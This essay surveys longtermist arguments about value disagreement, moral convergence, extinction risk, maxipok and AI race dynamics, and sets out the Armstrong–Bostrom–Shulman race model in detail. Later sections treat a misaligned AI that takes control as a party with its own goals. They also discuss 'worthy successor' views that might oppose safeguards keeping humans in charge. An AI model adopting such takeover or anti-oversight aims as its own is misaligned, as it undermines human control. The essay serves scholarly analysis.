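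Fussiness may arise partly because a future's value is the product of its scores on different features. Suppose there are five important features, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each scored between 0 and 1. A future with four perfect scores and one zero would be worth 0.8 if the scores were averaged, but it is worth 0 if they are multiplied. If the five scores are independent and every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the average product is ½ × ½ × ½ × ½ × ½, or about 0.03. Only one future in four scores above 0.034. A future at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.48, so the average future is worth about 6.5 percent as much.

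Disagreement does much less harm when people add up weighted goods. In Tomasik's model, which works this way, two people with somewhat different weights can like each other's favourite changes almost as much as their own. So the harm from disagreement depends partly on whether a flaw only subtracts from a future's value or also makes everything else in it less valuable. People seem to judge some flaws in the second way. For instance, someone may consider a world of happy slaves nearly worthless, however happy the slaves are.

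The multiplicative model can also produce absurdly small numbers. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* argues that with hundreds of factors, the average future could have around 10⁻²⁰ of the value of a near-best one. That figure is about right, or even too high, if "best" means a perfect score on every factor, since the average product of a hundred factors is below 10⁻³⁰. But MacAskill defines the best feasible future as the 99.99th percentile, and hardly any future does well on all hundred factors, so by the same arithmetic the 99.99th percentile is only about ten times as good as the average. The model therefore supports the claim that most futures fall far short of the best feasible one, but not by twenty orders of magnitude.

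MacAskill and Moorhouse also give an argument that does not depend on multiplication. On some views, value is unbounded and roughly linear in resources, so twice as many galaxies, used equally well, are twice as good. About 20 billion galaxies are within humanity's reach, so an ideal civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about a 20-billionth of the possible value. Achieving most of that value would also require using the galaxies in the right way, because a few uses of matter and energy may produce far more value than all the others.

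Their evidence for this last point includes a preliminary survey in which people compared their most intense experience with their second most intense. More than half said the first was at least twice as intense, and many gave much higher ratios. This lends some support to the idea that good things vary enormously in size, but the survey measured how people remember their own lives, not which futures they would prefer. Someone who has had one overwhelming experience may not want to fill the universe with copies of it.

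Two parties with different linear views may compete for galaxies as Tomasik's makers of paperclips and staples compete for steel. Someone with a bounded view, on which value has a ceiling, seems easier to live with, but in practice behaves like someone with a linear view if the ceiling applies to the universe as a whole, which may contain countless alien civilisations. Humanity can affect only a tiny part of that total, and a short enough piece of any smooth curve is nearly straight.

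Suppose instead that the ceiling applies to the difference humanity makes, and that *n* good star systems are worth n/(n + 1), so that one is worth 0.5 and a vast number nearly 1. Much then depends on how the person counts bad things. Suppose she counts them separately, so that *n* bad star systems are worth −n/(n + 1). A civilisation that fills the reachable universe with good star systems but has one bad one scores almost 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and a second bad one lowers the score to about 0.33. Someone who judges this way can let others own nearly all the galaxies, but she will come into conflict with them over what they do there, because even one bad star system matters a great deal to her.

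If she instead subtracts the bad star systems from the good ones before applying the formula, one or two bad systems make almost no difference, and her view is easygoing. MacAskill and Moorhouse find this way of counting implausible. It implies that if a million galaxies of misery exactly cancelled a million galaxies of joy, adding one happy star system would turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly-great one.

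### Are other people's ideals as bad as paperclips?

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made an earlier and starker version of the argument in *Value is Fragile*. He claims that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals in detail. He worries about a powerful AI with slightly wrong goals. If its makers left out only the human dislike of repetition, it might replay one highly optimised experience until the end of time. If they left out the wish for experiences to be about something real, it might have the feeling of finding a perfect lover or helping a friend without doing either. If they left out the value of experience itself, it might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them.

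Yudkowsky says that more than one omission would be fatal on its own, but not that every omission would. He would welcome a future unlike the present, even a galaxy of strange beings whose pleasures and projects he could not understand. But he thinks that such a future has to develop from human values, because a mind without them would have no reason to create it and might prefer to cover everything in paperclips.

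The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *An even deeper atheism*, asks what happens when we apply this reasoning to human beings. He reconstructs it using a version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what people care about once they optimize strongly for it. Two sets of values may agree about the few options that people ordinarily face. But a very powerful agent can search an enormous range of options for the one that scores highest on its own values, and at that extreme the two sets may be unrelated. The chosen option could then be about as good, by the other set's standards, as a random arrangement of matter. Carlsmith doesn't regard this as a proof, and notes that someone would have to explain when and why the agreement breaks down.

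The argument could apply to people as well as machines. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with endlessly repeated bliss, or with wonderful experiences inside a simulation, two of the outcomes that Yudkowsky says would destroy nearly everything of value. Classical utilitarians and negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering, often read the same blogs and think in the same style. Yet given unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might be satisfied with an empty one. Classical utilitarians could also disagree about which kind of pleasure is best. People who mainly want good things for themselves, their families or their countries would disagree even without philosophical differences.

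Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares everyday morality to a stretch of the San Francisco Bay Area's rail network where it doesn't matter which train you take, because they all stop at the same stations. Utilitarians, religious believers and libertarians all agree that you should give to charity and not rob the poor. Further along the track, the lines split, and one goes to Richmond while another goes to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map.

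Yudkowsky's defenders could say that people would agree after enough reflection. Carlsmith calls this "a strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". Without it, he thinks, the argument that small differences in values are ruinous has no obvious stopping place. It would imply that people should not trust their neighbours with the future, or even themselves after reading a good book or having indigestion. He thinks the premises lead toward this conclusion but does not present it as his own view, and he expects that a great many people would make a far better future than paperclips.

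A commenter on Carlsmith's essay argues that if adding people with different values were bad for us, ordinary population growth would be too, and doubts that a world of 800 million people would be a better place to live than one of 8 billion. That seems right, but Carlsmith's argument concerns a single agent that rearranges everything to suit itself, whereas people in a crowded world trade with each other and limit each other's power. People with different values may therefore be good neighbours even if we would hate the futures they consider best.

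### Would reflection bring people together?

Moral realists believe that there are objective facts about value. If they are right, careful thinkers might converge because they are all investigating the same facts. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that realism would make convergence more likely, but doubt that it would be enough. The true morality might strike most people as alien. Some philosophers hold that believing an act is wrong automatically gives a person some motive to avoid it. If so, people may prefer not to learn what morality requires, just as some people avoid lectures about giving to charity. Others hold that a person can have the belief without the motive, so people may learn what morality requires and not care, just as some people agree with the lectures but don't give.

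These examples show that convergence in belief would not guarantee a shared future, but not that a whole civilisation would spend millions of years ignoring what it knew, especially if acting on it came to require little sacrifice.

If moral realism is false, no external fact leads people to the same answer. Even two people who had both become classical utilitarians would still have to decide what pleasure is, which brains or computers produce it most efficiently, and which of countless possible experiences are the best, including many that no human has ever had. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the two are very unlikely to choose the same experience from so many. People can also reflect in different ways, because they have to decide how much to trust their first intuitions, how much to value a simple theory, and how much they are willing to let reflection change them.

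MacAskill and Moorhouse think that either broad agreement among all kinds of minds or almost none is more likely than the common middle view, in which humans would agree with each other but not with aliens or AIs. People who hold the middle view point out that humans share bodies, genes and much of their upbringing. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if the target is very narrow, shared human nature is not specific enough to lead everyone to it, and that whatever did lead everyone there, such as unusually strong arguments, would probably work on aliens too.

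This argument is persuasive only if people remain fussy about which future they get. Human nature clearly rules out some futures, since hardly anybody wants a universe of paperclips. But it may leave many that are full of friendship, discovery and play, and people who would be happy with any of these do not have to agree on one. Nobody has watched a society reflect for a thousand years, so neither side can say with confidence how many such futures there are.

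Reflection would also remove mistakes, including factual ones like those behind the dispute over contraceptives for deer. People also reason badly from principles they share, and sometimes see the error as soon as somebody points it out. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect advanced AI to help with both kinds of mistake, but they argue that people who make no mistakes can still start from different values. Correcting mistakes could even create conflict. A preservationist and a welfarist may both support a nature reserve because the welfarist wrongly believes that its animals are mostly content. Once she learns how many of them starve, she will stop supporting the reserve and the two will disagree.

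Nor is it certain that people would want to hear the results. Politicians tend to choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice, not whether it is wrong. MacAskill and Moorhouse also imagine someone buying a birthday present for a partner. He may suspect that after many years of ethical reflection he would no longer think it fair to favour his partner over a stranger, and buy the present anyway. So the values that shape the future may be those of people who stopped reflecting at a point that suited them. (Institutions could encourage people to go on for longer, which raises problems of its own.)

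### Values that are easy to satisfy

Conflict could stay mild even without agreement if most people's values were easy to satisfy. If one group wants a pleasant civilisation in the Milky Way and another wants every other galaxy, both can have nearly everything they want. People who want ordinary good things for themselves also tend to benefit less from each addition as they get more, so they might have little to fight about in a rich enough world.

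MacAskill and Moorhouse think that great wealth would also have an opposite effect. Once people have satisfied their modest wishes, they will spend the rest of their resources on whatever wishes remain. Some of these will be altruistic, but others may be self-interested, such as living twice as long, owning twice as many galaxies, or having more shrines to oneself than a rival has. Billionaires today hold about $16 trillion, which would earn them $800 billion a year at a 5 percent return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 percent of that income. This is only weak evidence about people a million times richer, but it doesn't suggest that people automatically turn to the common good as they get richer.

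The way these numbers are defined gives a better reason to doubt that most people are fussy. They represent gambles, so someone who values a rival's best future at 1 out of 100 would give it up for a 2 percent chance of her own and a 98 percent chance of extinction. Many people would surely prefer the rival's future if it was peaceful and its inhabitants were happy. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that their conclusion is not intuitive, since it implies that many futures that seem wonderful, even if guaranteed, are worse than a 60–40 gamble between a near-best future and extinction. They add that it could still be wrong to take such a gamble on behalf of others.

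That last point doesn't help much here, because someone who would hope for the safe future, and not merely choose it out of duty, has easygoing values. MacAskill and Moorhouse show that such values are hard to turn into a tidy theory. A person can hold them anyway and know what she would fight for, but she might not keep them after reflection. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that reflection might make people more likely to adopt linear views.

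MacAskill thinks that if different minds would broadly converge, he would probably end up caring a great deal about the cosmos as a whole. If they wouldn't, he expects his considered preferences to stay closer to common sense. If other people are like him, values would be easier to satisfy in a world where they don't converge. But a few people with linear views and a lot of power would be enough to change this.

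In his earlier book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill roughly estimated that, if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is less than 1 percent of what it could be. He raised his estimate to nearly 10 percent because of some of the arguments about convergence and compromise, then lowered it to between 5 and 10 percent after closer study. He and Moorhouse place more hope in a minority who reach the right view and trade with everyone else than in general agreement.

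MacAskill illustrates what such numbers imply with an 80 percent chance of survival this century and a future that, if we survive, is worth 10 percent of its potential. Guaranteeing survival would add 0.2 × 10 = 2 percentage points of the best feasible value. Guaranteeing that a surviving civilisation reached its full potential would add 0.8 × 90 = 72 points, or 36 times as much. These are one philosopher's judgements, and they measure value by the correct moral view or by one person's considered preferences. If two opponents each expect 10 percent by their own standards, neither is withholding the missing 90 percent from the other. Both might gain from avoiding a dull or cruel civilisation that neither wants.

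### Recognisably human futures and worthy successors

In 2026 Moorhouse described a disagreement that may turn into a fork of this kind. Some people think that a great future has to be recognisably human, or at least carry on human values in many particular ways. A future run by AI systems might seem empty to these people, even if the systems reflected carefully and did nothing cruel. Moorhouse calls this a "humanity forever" view. Others think that a great future has to be radically different from the present, perhaps with other kinds of beings in charge. The writer Dan Faggella, for example, has promoted building a "worthy successor" to humanity.

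People who think human values have special importance and people who support worthy AI successors both want to avoid an AI that kills everyone and then does nothing worthwhile. Their top priorities may therefore be the same, and they could support the same safety research for years. They would openly disagree when somebody had to decide whether AI systems should vote, own property or settle other stars. MacAskill notes that if digital beings had full voting rights, they could soon outnumber humans and control most of society. The first group might then consider almost everything lost. The second group might think the same if humans kept control and owned the digital beings as property.

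Reflection could settle some of the disagreement. The parties may disagree about whether machines can be conscious, or how alien their interests would be, and those questions may have answers. The two camps are also not complete opposites, since Yudkowsky wants human values to continue but doesn't object to beings who look and live nothing like us. Yet two people could agree on every fact about a successor civilisation, including that its members were wise, kind and happy, and still disagree about whether it mattered that none of them were human.

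The severity of the conflict depends on what each side wants. A successor civilisation could leave human communities alone and lose almost nothing if the first group only wants those communities to survive on Earth and a few other planets, but not if the group wants humans to decide what happens in every galaxy. Similarly, some supporters of successors may only want them to exist, while others may object to any star going to slower and less capable minds.

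## Is preventing extinction in everyone's interest?

An engineered virus that killed everyone could ruin the plans of people who want humans to run the future forever and of people who want to hand it to wiser machines. Preventing extinction therefore looks like the one long-term project everybody can support. On this view, reducing the risk of extinction increases the total value available to all sides, while most other ways of shaping the future, such as deciding who governs it, give one side a larger share of that value.

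The claim that preventing extinction is in everyone's interest assumes that each party prefers the other parties' futures to an empty one, and that survival does not change who prevails. If a plan prevents extinction but also gives one party control of the future, the others may lose more than they gain.

The first premise is stronger than it needs to be. Suppose that if civilisation survives, a party's own values prevail with probability q and a rival's prevail otherwise. As in the three-outcome example, the party values its own best future at 100, the empty future at 0 and the rival's best future at x. Survival is then worth

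100q + x(1 − q)

to the party, which is positive whenever x is above −100q/(1 − q). For a party with an even chance of prevailing, the limit is −100, as before. If its chance is one in ten, the limit is about −11, and if its chance is one in a hundred, the limit is about −1. So a small minority that mildly dislikes what everyone else is going to build may prefer no future at all, while a powerful group with exactly the same opinions would want the future to go ahead.

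### Who might prefer extinction?

Human extinction would not necessarily leave the world empty. If a pandemic killed every human and no other animal, the preservationist would get the wild nature without human interference that she wanted. The welfarist would expect deer to go on starving for millions of years with nobody left to help them. Preventing such a pandemic would then be one more thing for the two to fight about. (In practice, most people who love wilderness also love some people.)

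A more widely discussed reason for doubt comes from downside-focused views, which prioritize preventing very bad outcomes, usually extreme suffering, over creating good ones. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, points out that people who try to bring about a long, happy future may make it long without making it happy. Their efforts therefore raise the chance of a long, miserable future as well as a long, happy one.

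Suppose preventing some catastrophe adds 0.09 to the probability of a future with 100 units of happiness and 0.01 to the probability of a future with 100 units of suffering. Someone who weights happiness and suffering equally counts this as a gain of 8 (9 − 1). Someone who thinks a unit of suffering matters 20 times as much as a unit of happiness counts it as a loss of 11 (9 − 20). They could disagree about whether to prevent the catastrophe even if they agreed about every probability.

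People can also arrive at this position without starting from a special concern for suffering. *Beyond Existential Risk* considers the view that there is a limit to how good a future can be but no limit to how bad it can be. This has some intuitive appeal, because a wonderful society doesn't seem ten times better if it is ten times larger, but a hell ten times larger does seem about ten times worse. Civilisation could reach roughly 10²² star systems. If a happy civilisation around one star is already close to the limit of goodness, a universe full of torment would be over 10²² times as bad as the best future is good. Survival would then be bad in expectation if the chance of such a universe is greater than one in 10²², so someone who thinks a pleasant, modest future is good enough could end up favouring extinction.

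Brauner and Grosse-Holz defend a more hopeful answer in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*. They first imagine that people spread today's world, including its farmed and wild animals, into space. In their model, the result is good if each creature counts in proportion to its number of neurons and bad if it counts in proportion to the square root of that number. If one brain has a million times as many neurons as another, it counts a million times as much under the first rule but only a thousand times as much under the second. The second rule therefore gives far more weight to the enormous numbers of small animals, most of which die young. They conclude that this exercise leaves the question open.

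They put more weight on what powerful future beings are likely to want. These beings may value the same things as we do, or things we are indifferent to, but they are very unlikely to value exactly the things we think are bad. If they can shape the world as they like, their deliberate efforts should do more good than harm.

This argument is weaker when nobody intends the harm. Brauner and Grosse-Holz themselves mention factory farms, which exist because people like to eat meat, not because anyone wants chickens to suffer. A future civilisation could cause far more suffering in the same way. They also accept that a strongly downside-focused person may reject space settlement even if it brings a much better balance of happiness to suffering than today's, because more beings would still mean more suffering in total.

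One reply is that if humans survive, they can decide whether to settle space later, when they know more. Brauner and Grosse-Holz don't think this helps much, because the civilisations that would cause the most suffering are probably run by indifferent or malicious agents, who would make a worse decision than people could make today.

They offer downside-focused readers two better reasons to care about survival. The first is that if humans die out, someone worse may settle space instead, such as aliens or an AI that humans built and failed to control. Suppose the probability of this is p, and the newcomers would cause k times as much suffering as humans would. Leaving aside suffering humans might relieve elsewhere, human survival reduces expected suffering only if p × k is greater than 1. If p is 0.2, for example, the newcomers would have to cause more than five times as much suffering as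 humans. Nobody has good evidence about the value of p or k.

The second reason is that the same work often also prevents smaller catastrophes. A nuclear war is more likely to kill a large part of humanity than all of it. The survivors might rebuild and eventually settle space anyway, perhaps under crueller governments than if the war had not happened. If so, preventing the war would affect what kind of people settle space more than whether people settle it at all. Brauner and Grosse-Holz add that preventing extinction often requires countries to cooperate, which makes other bad outcomes less likely. They conclude that efforts to prevent extinction are positive in expectation on most views that judge actions by their consequences, but only neutral on some.

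Pilz, Bergman and colleagues explain in a reply why reducing extinction risk could instead be negative in expectation. Someone with a strongly downside-focused view can also accept that peace and cooperation are valuable and promote them directly, without any special interest in preventing extinction. The case for survival is therefore good on many views but not all, and it depends on the cause of extinction.

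### Dangers that nearly everyone wants to avoid

Tremlett (2025), in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, suggested asking in an online debate whether any way of improving the future has moral support as broad as reducing extinction risk. Baumann (2020), in *Common ground for longtermists*, had already proposed some candidates. He argues that people who want a flourishing future and people who mainly want to prevent extreme suffering agree on more than their disputes about extinction suggest.

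Both groups have reason to prevent a war between great powers. Such a war could kill everyone, which the first group fears most. It could also leave the world to brutal or desperate rulers who cause suffering on a vast scale, which the second group fears most. Both also have reason to prevent a permanent dictatorship, especially a cruel one, and to stop people from building dangerous technologies before they understand the risks.

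Even so, the two groups might not share a plan. Suppose that in some future, 99 percent of people have wonderful lives and 1 percent are in constant agony. Nearly everyone would welcome a cure for the agony. Preventing that future would also prevent the agony, but only someone who thinks the suffering outweighs the good lives would welcome doing so. *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction* argues that people who judge actions by their consequences, people who emphasise duties and people who emphasise virtues can all value preventing s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. That seems right as long as the way of preventing s-risks leaves the rest of the future intact.

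Baumann is writing for longtermists who mostly agree that the wellbeing of all sentient beings matters, and he notes that their views are uncommon in wider society. Support for preventing tyranny is not quite universal either, since a would-be dictator does not want to prevent his own dictatorship, and people who oppose tyranny may disagree about whether a particular government is tyrannical. Still, preventing a major war probably has wider support than preventing extinction as such, because it also appeals to people who are unsure whether survival is good.

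Baumann does not consider it uncooperative to work against extinction, since many value systems have an interest in doing so.

### When survival changes who prevails

The second premise was that survival does not change who prevails. "Maxipok", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's best-known rule for thinking about the long run, gives survival a great deal of weight without addressing whether this is true. Under this rule, people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Bostrom (2013) argues in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* that, on many theories of value, even a fairly small reduction in existential risk has enormous expected value.

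Existential catastrophes include extinction and any permanent and drastic loss of the potential for desirable development. Parties with different values disagree about what is desirable. A preservationist might call it a catastrophe if every planet with life became a managed park, while a welfarist might say the same about a galaxy of untouched wilderness. If both followed maxipok, they could work against each other, because the rule gives parties a common goal only where they agree on what counts as a catastrophe.

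Even if everyone agrees that extinction would be bad, preventing it may do more harm than good. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a world in which small terrorist groups can make weapons capable of killing everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1 percent to 0. But it would also lock in more authoritarian control and less cultural and moral diversity, making the future 5 percent less valuable at every later time. Someone following Maxipok, the principle of maximizing the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, would choose the world government even though the loss of value outweighs the reduction in risk.

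MacAskill and Assadi split the effect of an action into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if civilisation avoids it. The change in expected value is

(P_new − P_old) × K_old + P_new × (K_new − K_old).

If the future would be worth 100 without the world government, the first part is 0.01 × 100 = 1 and the second is 1 × (95 − 100) = −5. The government therefore makes the future 4 points worse in expectation, even though it removes the risk of extinction.

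The calculation assumes that everyone agrees about the 5 percent. Suppose instead that the new government would enforce one group's values, making the future 5 percent better for that group. The group would gain 6 points, while everyone else would still lose 4. Both sides want to prevent terrorism, but they have good reason to fight over whether to do it this way.

Maxipok would be safer advice if nearly all futures were either close to worthless or close to some very high value, and nobody could move them far from these two levels. MacAskill and Assadi call this premise Dichotomy. One argument for it is that any civilisation that is good enough might eventually be drawn towards a nearly ideal form, much as a planet's gravity captures an object that passes close enough. Another is that a civilisation either makes "valorium", their name for the best use of matter and energy, or achieves almost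 nothing of value.

These two arguments have opposite implications for conflict. If all reasonably good civilisations end up nearly ideal, there is little reason to fight over which one survives. But suppose only valorium matters, and two parties disagree about what it is. Each will then think the other's victory is almost as bad as extinction, so for each, maximising the chance of an OK outcome means trying to defeat the other.

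MacAskill and Assadi reject the first argument for reasons similar to those for doubting convergence after reflection. They are unsure whether the best use of resources is so much better than the rest. They also warn against basing that view on the fact that almost every possible arrangement of matter is worthless, since this doesn't mean that almost every likely arrangement is. For example, very few possible arrangements of matter are working cars, but General Motors reliably produces them.

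They also argue that Dichotomy can fail even if valorium is all that matters, because several groups might divide up space. If the groups that make valorium control a third of the galaxies, the future has about a third of its possible value, and if they control half, it has about half. This is a strong objection to Dichotomy, as long as no single group takes everything. But it also means that every group has a reason to compete for territory, even when nobody is at risk of extinction.

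When MacAskill and Assadi (2026) presented the argument on the EA Forum as *Against Maxipok*, a commenter objected that maxipok is a heuristic, which cannot be true or false. The commenter quoted Bostrom's description of it as at best "a rule of thumb" and thought people should judge it by how often it leads to good decisions compared with other rules. That is a fair defence of using maxipok to choose between, say, vaccine research and asteroid detection, but a weaker one when the plan for survival also determines who will be in charge.

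How much a party should care about survival compared with its own chance of prevailing depends on how much it values its rivals' futures. Suppose civilisation has an 80 percent chance of surviving and, if it does, a party has a 10 percent chance of prevailing. The table shows what the party gains from raising each of these chances by one percentage point.

| Value of the rivals' future | Gain from 1 point of survival | Gain from 1 point of share | Share compared with survival |
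|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.91 | 0.08 | 0.09 times as valuable |
| 50 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.7 times |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 4 times |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 8 times |
| −10 | 0.01 | 0.88 | 88 times |

A party that values its rivals' future almost as much as its own should put nearly all its effort into survival. If it values its rivals' future below about 41, raising its own share by a point is worth more to it than raising the chance of survival by a point. If it values its rivals' future at 0, survival matters only because it gives the party a chance to prevail.

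The comparison assumes that a point of survival probability and a point of share are equally easy to gain. If a point of share takes ten times as much effort, even a party that places no value on its rivals' future does better to work on survival. So two groups that despise each other's ideals might still cooperate to prevent extinction, but only while there are easy ways to reduce the risk.

### Is a misaligned AI one of the parties?

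A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from those its makers intended. If such an AI took control and filled the galaxy with something no human wanted, people with very different values would all lose. Counting only human values, preventing this would raise the total value achieved, but the AI would lose its best future.

Suppose that parties A and B, with the same values as before, both value the AI's future at 0, while the AI values its own future at 100 and any human future at 0. If A and B move 0.1 of probability from the AI's future to their own futures, split equally between them, each gains 6 points and the AI loses 10. This raises the total if only humans count as parties, but if the AI counts too, it shifts shares from the AI to A and B.

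An AI can be a party to the conflict without being conscious. If it ranks possible futures and acts on that ranking, the other parties have to take its plans into account, just as a chess player has to take account of a chess program's moves. Whether its losses matter morally is a separate question. A deer, by contrast, can suffer but has no plans for the long-run future. It depends on the welfarist to act on its behalf, and the preservationist may say that she does too.

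The choice of parties also affects what "survival" means. MacAskill and Assadi point out that a civilisation started by humans could survive an AI takeover, so wanting it to survive is not in itself a reason to work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Yet Ord's *The Precipice* gives alignment higher priority than work on any other existential risk. Someone who agrees with Ord must care about who or what survives, not just whether something does.

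Some people see value in a future controlled by AI. Those who hope AI will be a "worthy successor" to humanity want to prevent a takeover that leaves nothing worthwhile behind, but they might object to safeguards that keep humans in charge forever.

A downside-focused person has more reason to support AI alignment than pandemic prevention. A pandemic that wiped out humanity would probably prevent anyone from Earth from settling space, at least for a very long time, while a misaligned AI might settle space itself and could create vast numbers of suffering minds because they were useful. But she might also fear partial success at alignment. If engineers told an AI to create as many happy minds as possible and got the definition of happiness slightly wrong, the result could contain far more misery than a universe of paperclips. She might therefore prefer research that prevents the worst failures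 to research that aims straight for utopia.

### How the contest can cause the catastrophe

So far, the risk of extinction has been separate from the contest over shares, but parties can also create the risk by competing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this with several teams racing to build the first powerful AI.

Each of n teams has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. When µ is large, capability matters a lot compared with the advantage from skipping precautions.

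A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is called enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who succeeds, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. In the three-outcome example, each party valued the other's best future at 20 out of 100, which corresponds to an enmity of 0.8. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmities above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

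Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, and that all start with the same level of safety. If one of them cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e, so the cut brings a gain of εse/µ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε, which costs it ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

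s = µ/(en).

If µ is at least as large as en, they take full precautions.

With two teams, µ = 1 and an enmity of 0.8, each team chooses a safety level of 0.625. The chance of disaster is then 37.5 percent, and each team's expected utility is 0.375. If both took full precautions, each would still have an even chance of winning, and its expected utility would be 0.6. Neither team wants the extra danger, but each would gain by taking fewer precautions if the other took full ones.

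Armstrong and colleagues also derive formulas for the chance of disaster when each team knows only its own capability and when every team knows everyone's. When µ = 1, these formulas give the following chances.

| Enmity | Two teams, no information | Two teams, each knows its own capability | Two teams, both know both capabilities | Five teams, no information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% | 80% |
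| 0.8 | 38% | 63% | 59% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% | 60% |

Less enmity makes the race safer in every column. A larger µ does too, because teams gain less by cutting corners when skill matters more. More teams usually make the race more dangerous, but they can make it safer if each team knows only its own capability, because the weak teams then take the big risks and a weak team is unlikely to win against many rivals. In that case, with an enmity of 0.5 and µ = 5, increasing the number of teams from two to five reduces the risk from 3 percent to about 1.3 percent.

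The most surprising result is that knowing how close the race is makes it more dangerous. Suppose everyone knows that the leading team is ahead by 0.1. The second team could overtake it by choosing a safety level just over 0.1 lower. To deter this, the leader must keep its own safety level no higher than its lead divided by the enmity. With an enmity of 0.8, that is 0.1/0.8 = 0.125, so the chance of disaster is 87.5 percent. A leader that was 0.8 ahead could be completely safe. Teams that don't know the size of the lead can't adjust their safety levels to it.

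These figures are not forecasts, because the model assumes that taking precautions always slows a team down, that all teams are equally hostile to one another, and that teams know how dangerous each shortcut is. A team that mistakenly thought its AI was safe would behave differently, as would one that expected governments to punish recklessness. But the model shows how people who all want to survive can endanger their survival because they disagree about who should prevail. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims.

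People who want their own country or company to build powerful AI first may argue that a rival would use it to impose worse values. They are in effect arguing for high enmity. Suppose a team can either win with safety s or let a rival win with safety r. It prefers to win if s is greater than r × (1 − e), where e is enmity. If the rival's AI would be 90 percent safe and enmity is 0.8, the team prefers to win at any safety level above 18 percent, so it would rather run an 80 percent risk of disaster itself than let the rival run a 10 percent risk. If enmity is only 0.2, the team needs a safety level above 72 percent. Officials in Washington and Beijing could each follow this reasoning and conclude that their own side must hurry. A critic could argue that life under the rival's values would be better than the officials fear, or that neither side's values will prevail if the winner cannot control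 what it builds.

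## Does spreading one's values come at others' expense?

An actor can make a rival's victory less frightening by changing the rival's mind first. If a preservationist could get enough people to love wild nature as it is, she wouldn't need to control the future herself, because whoever did control it would want what she wants. The EA Forum's entry on *Moral advocacy* defines it as activities that aim to promote beneficial moral values. In practice, these are values the advocate considers beneficial, and other people may disagree.

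*Against moral advocacy* (Christiano, 2013) discusses people who try to make society care more about animals, God or their ancestors. They hope the change will last and eventually affect how society uses its resources. Christiano thinks it far-fetched that they could succeed, but his main objection is that success "would not be particularly desirable".

### What is a larger share worth?

Christiano sees moral advocacy as competition for a fixed amount of influence over future values, so one group's gain comes at others' expense. He also thinks the gain is smaller than it looks. He estimates that if another 10 percent of the world came to share his values, the effect on far-future values would make the future less than 1 percent better.

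An example with invented numbers shows how the gain could shrink so much. Christiano is strongly inclined to give some weight to other people's preferences where their values would still differ from his after reflection. Suppose he values a future built on his own considered values at 100 and one built on theirs at 80. Moving a tenth of the world's influence to his side would add 0.1 × (100 − 80) = 2 points. If only a third of that influence lasted into the far future, the gain would be about 0.7 points, less than 1 percent of the value he already placed on the future.

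He has a practical reason too. Altruists achieve much of what they do because the rest of the world broadly supports them, so he is glad to work on causes that most people consider good. (He adds some reasons from decision theory for cooperating even with people who may not return the favour.)

Two months earlier, Tomasik had come close to the opposite conclusion. He imagined Bob, who wants to fill the universe with "utilitronium", matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible. Most people find this prospect boring or horrible. Let P be the probability that humans survive and settle space, N the number of people competing to decide what happens then, and U the number who agree with Bob. If Bob values a universe of utilitronium at 1 and any other future at 0, and each competitor has an equal chance of deciding the outcome, the future is worth

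P × U/N

to him. Bob can raise P by X percent or U by Y percent. Either way, the product rises by the same percentage, so he should simply choose the larger of X and Y. Tomasik guessed that an organisation spending millions of dollars on extinction risk would be lucky to achieve an X of 0.1 percent, while one that promoted utilitronium might achieve a Y of 1, 5 or 10 percent.

A large Y is plausible only because Bob has so few allies. If 5,000 people out of 500 million agree with him, 50 converts increase their number by 1 percent. If 50 million already agree, even 50,000 converts increase it by only 0.1 percent.

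Tomasik also considered what happens if other futures have a small value, E, to Bob. Preventing extinction is then worth about

(X/Y) × (1 + E/(U/N))

times as much as spreading his values. With 5,000 supporters and an E of one in 10,000, the second factor is 11. If X is 0.1 percent and Y is 1 percent, preventing extinction comes out slightly ahead, at 1.1 times the value. If Y is 10 percent, spreading values is about nine times better. But suppose Bob thinks that what everyone else wants is even 1 percent as good as utilitronium. The second factor is then about 1,000, and preventing extinction is ten times better even with a Y of 10 percent. So the argument works best for people who consider almost everyone else's ideal future worthless.

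Tomasik noted that U/N should be the fraction of supporters in the far future, which may differ from the fraction an advocate achieves now. If only a tenth of a change in values lasts until then, roughly as Christiano's estimate implies, a Y of 1 percent today becomes 0.1 percent, no better than the X of a good extinction-risk organisation.

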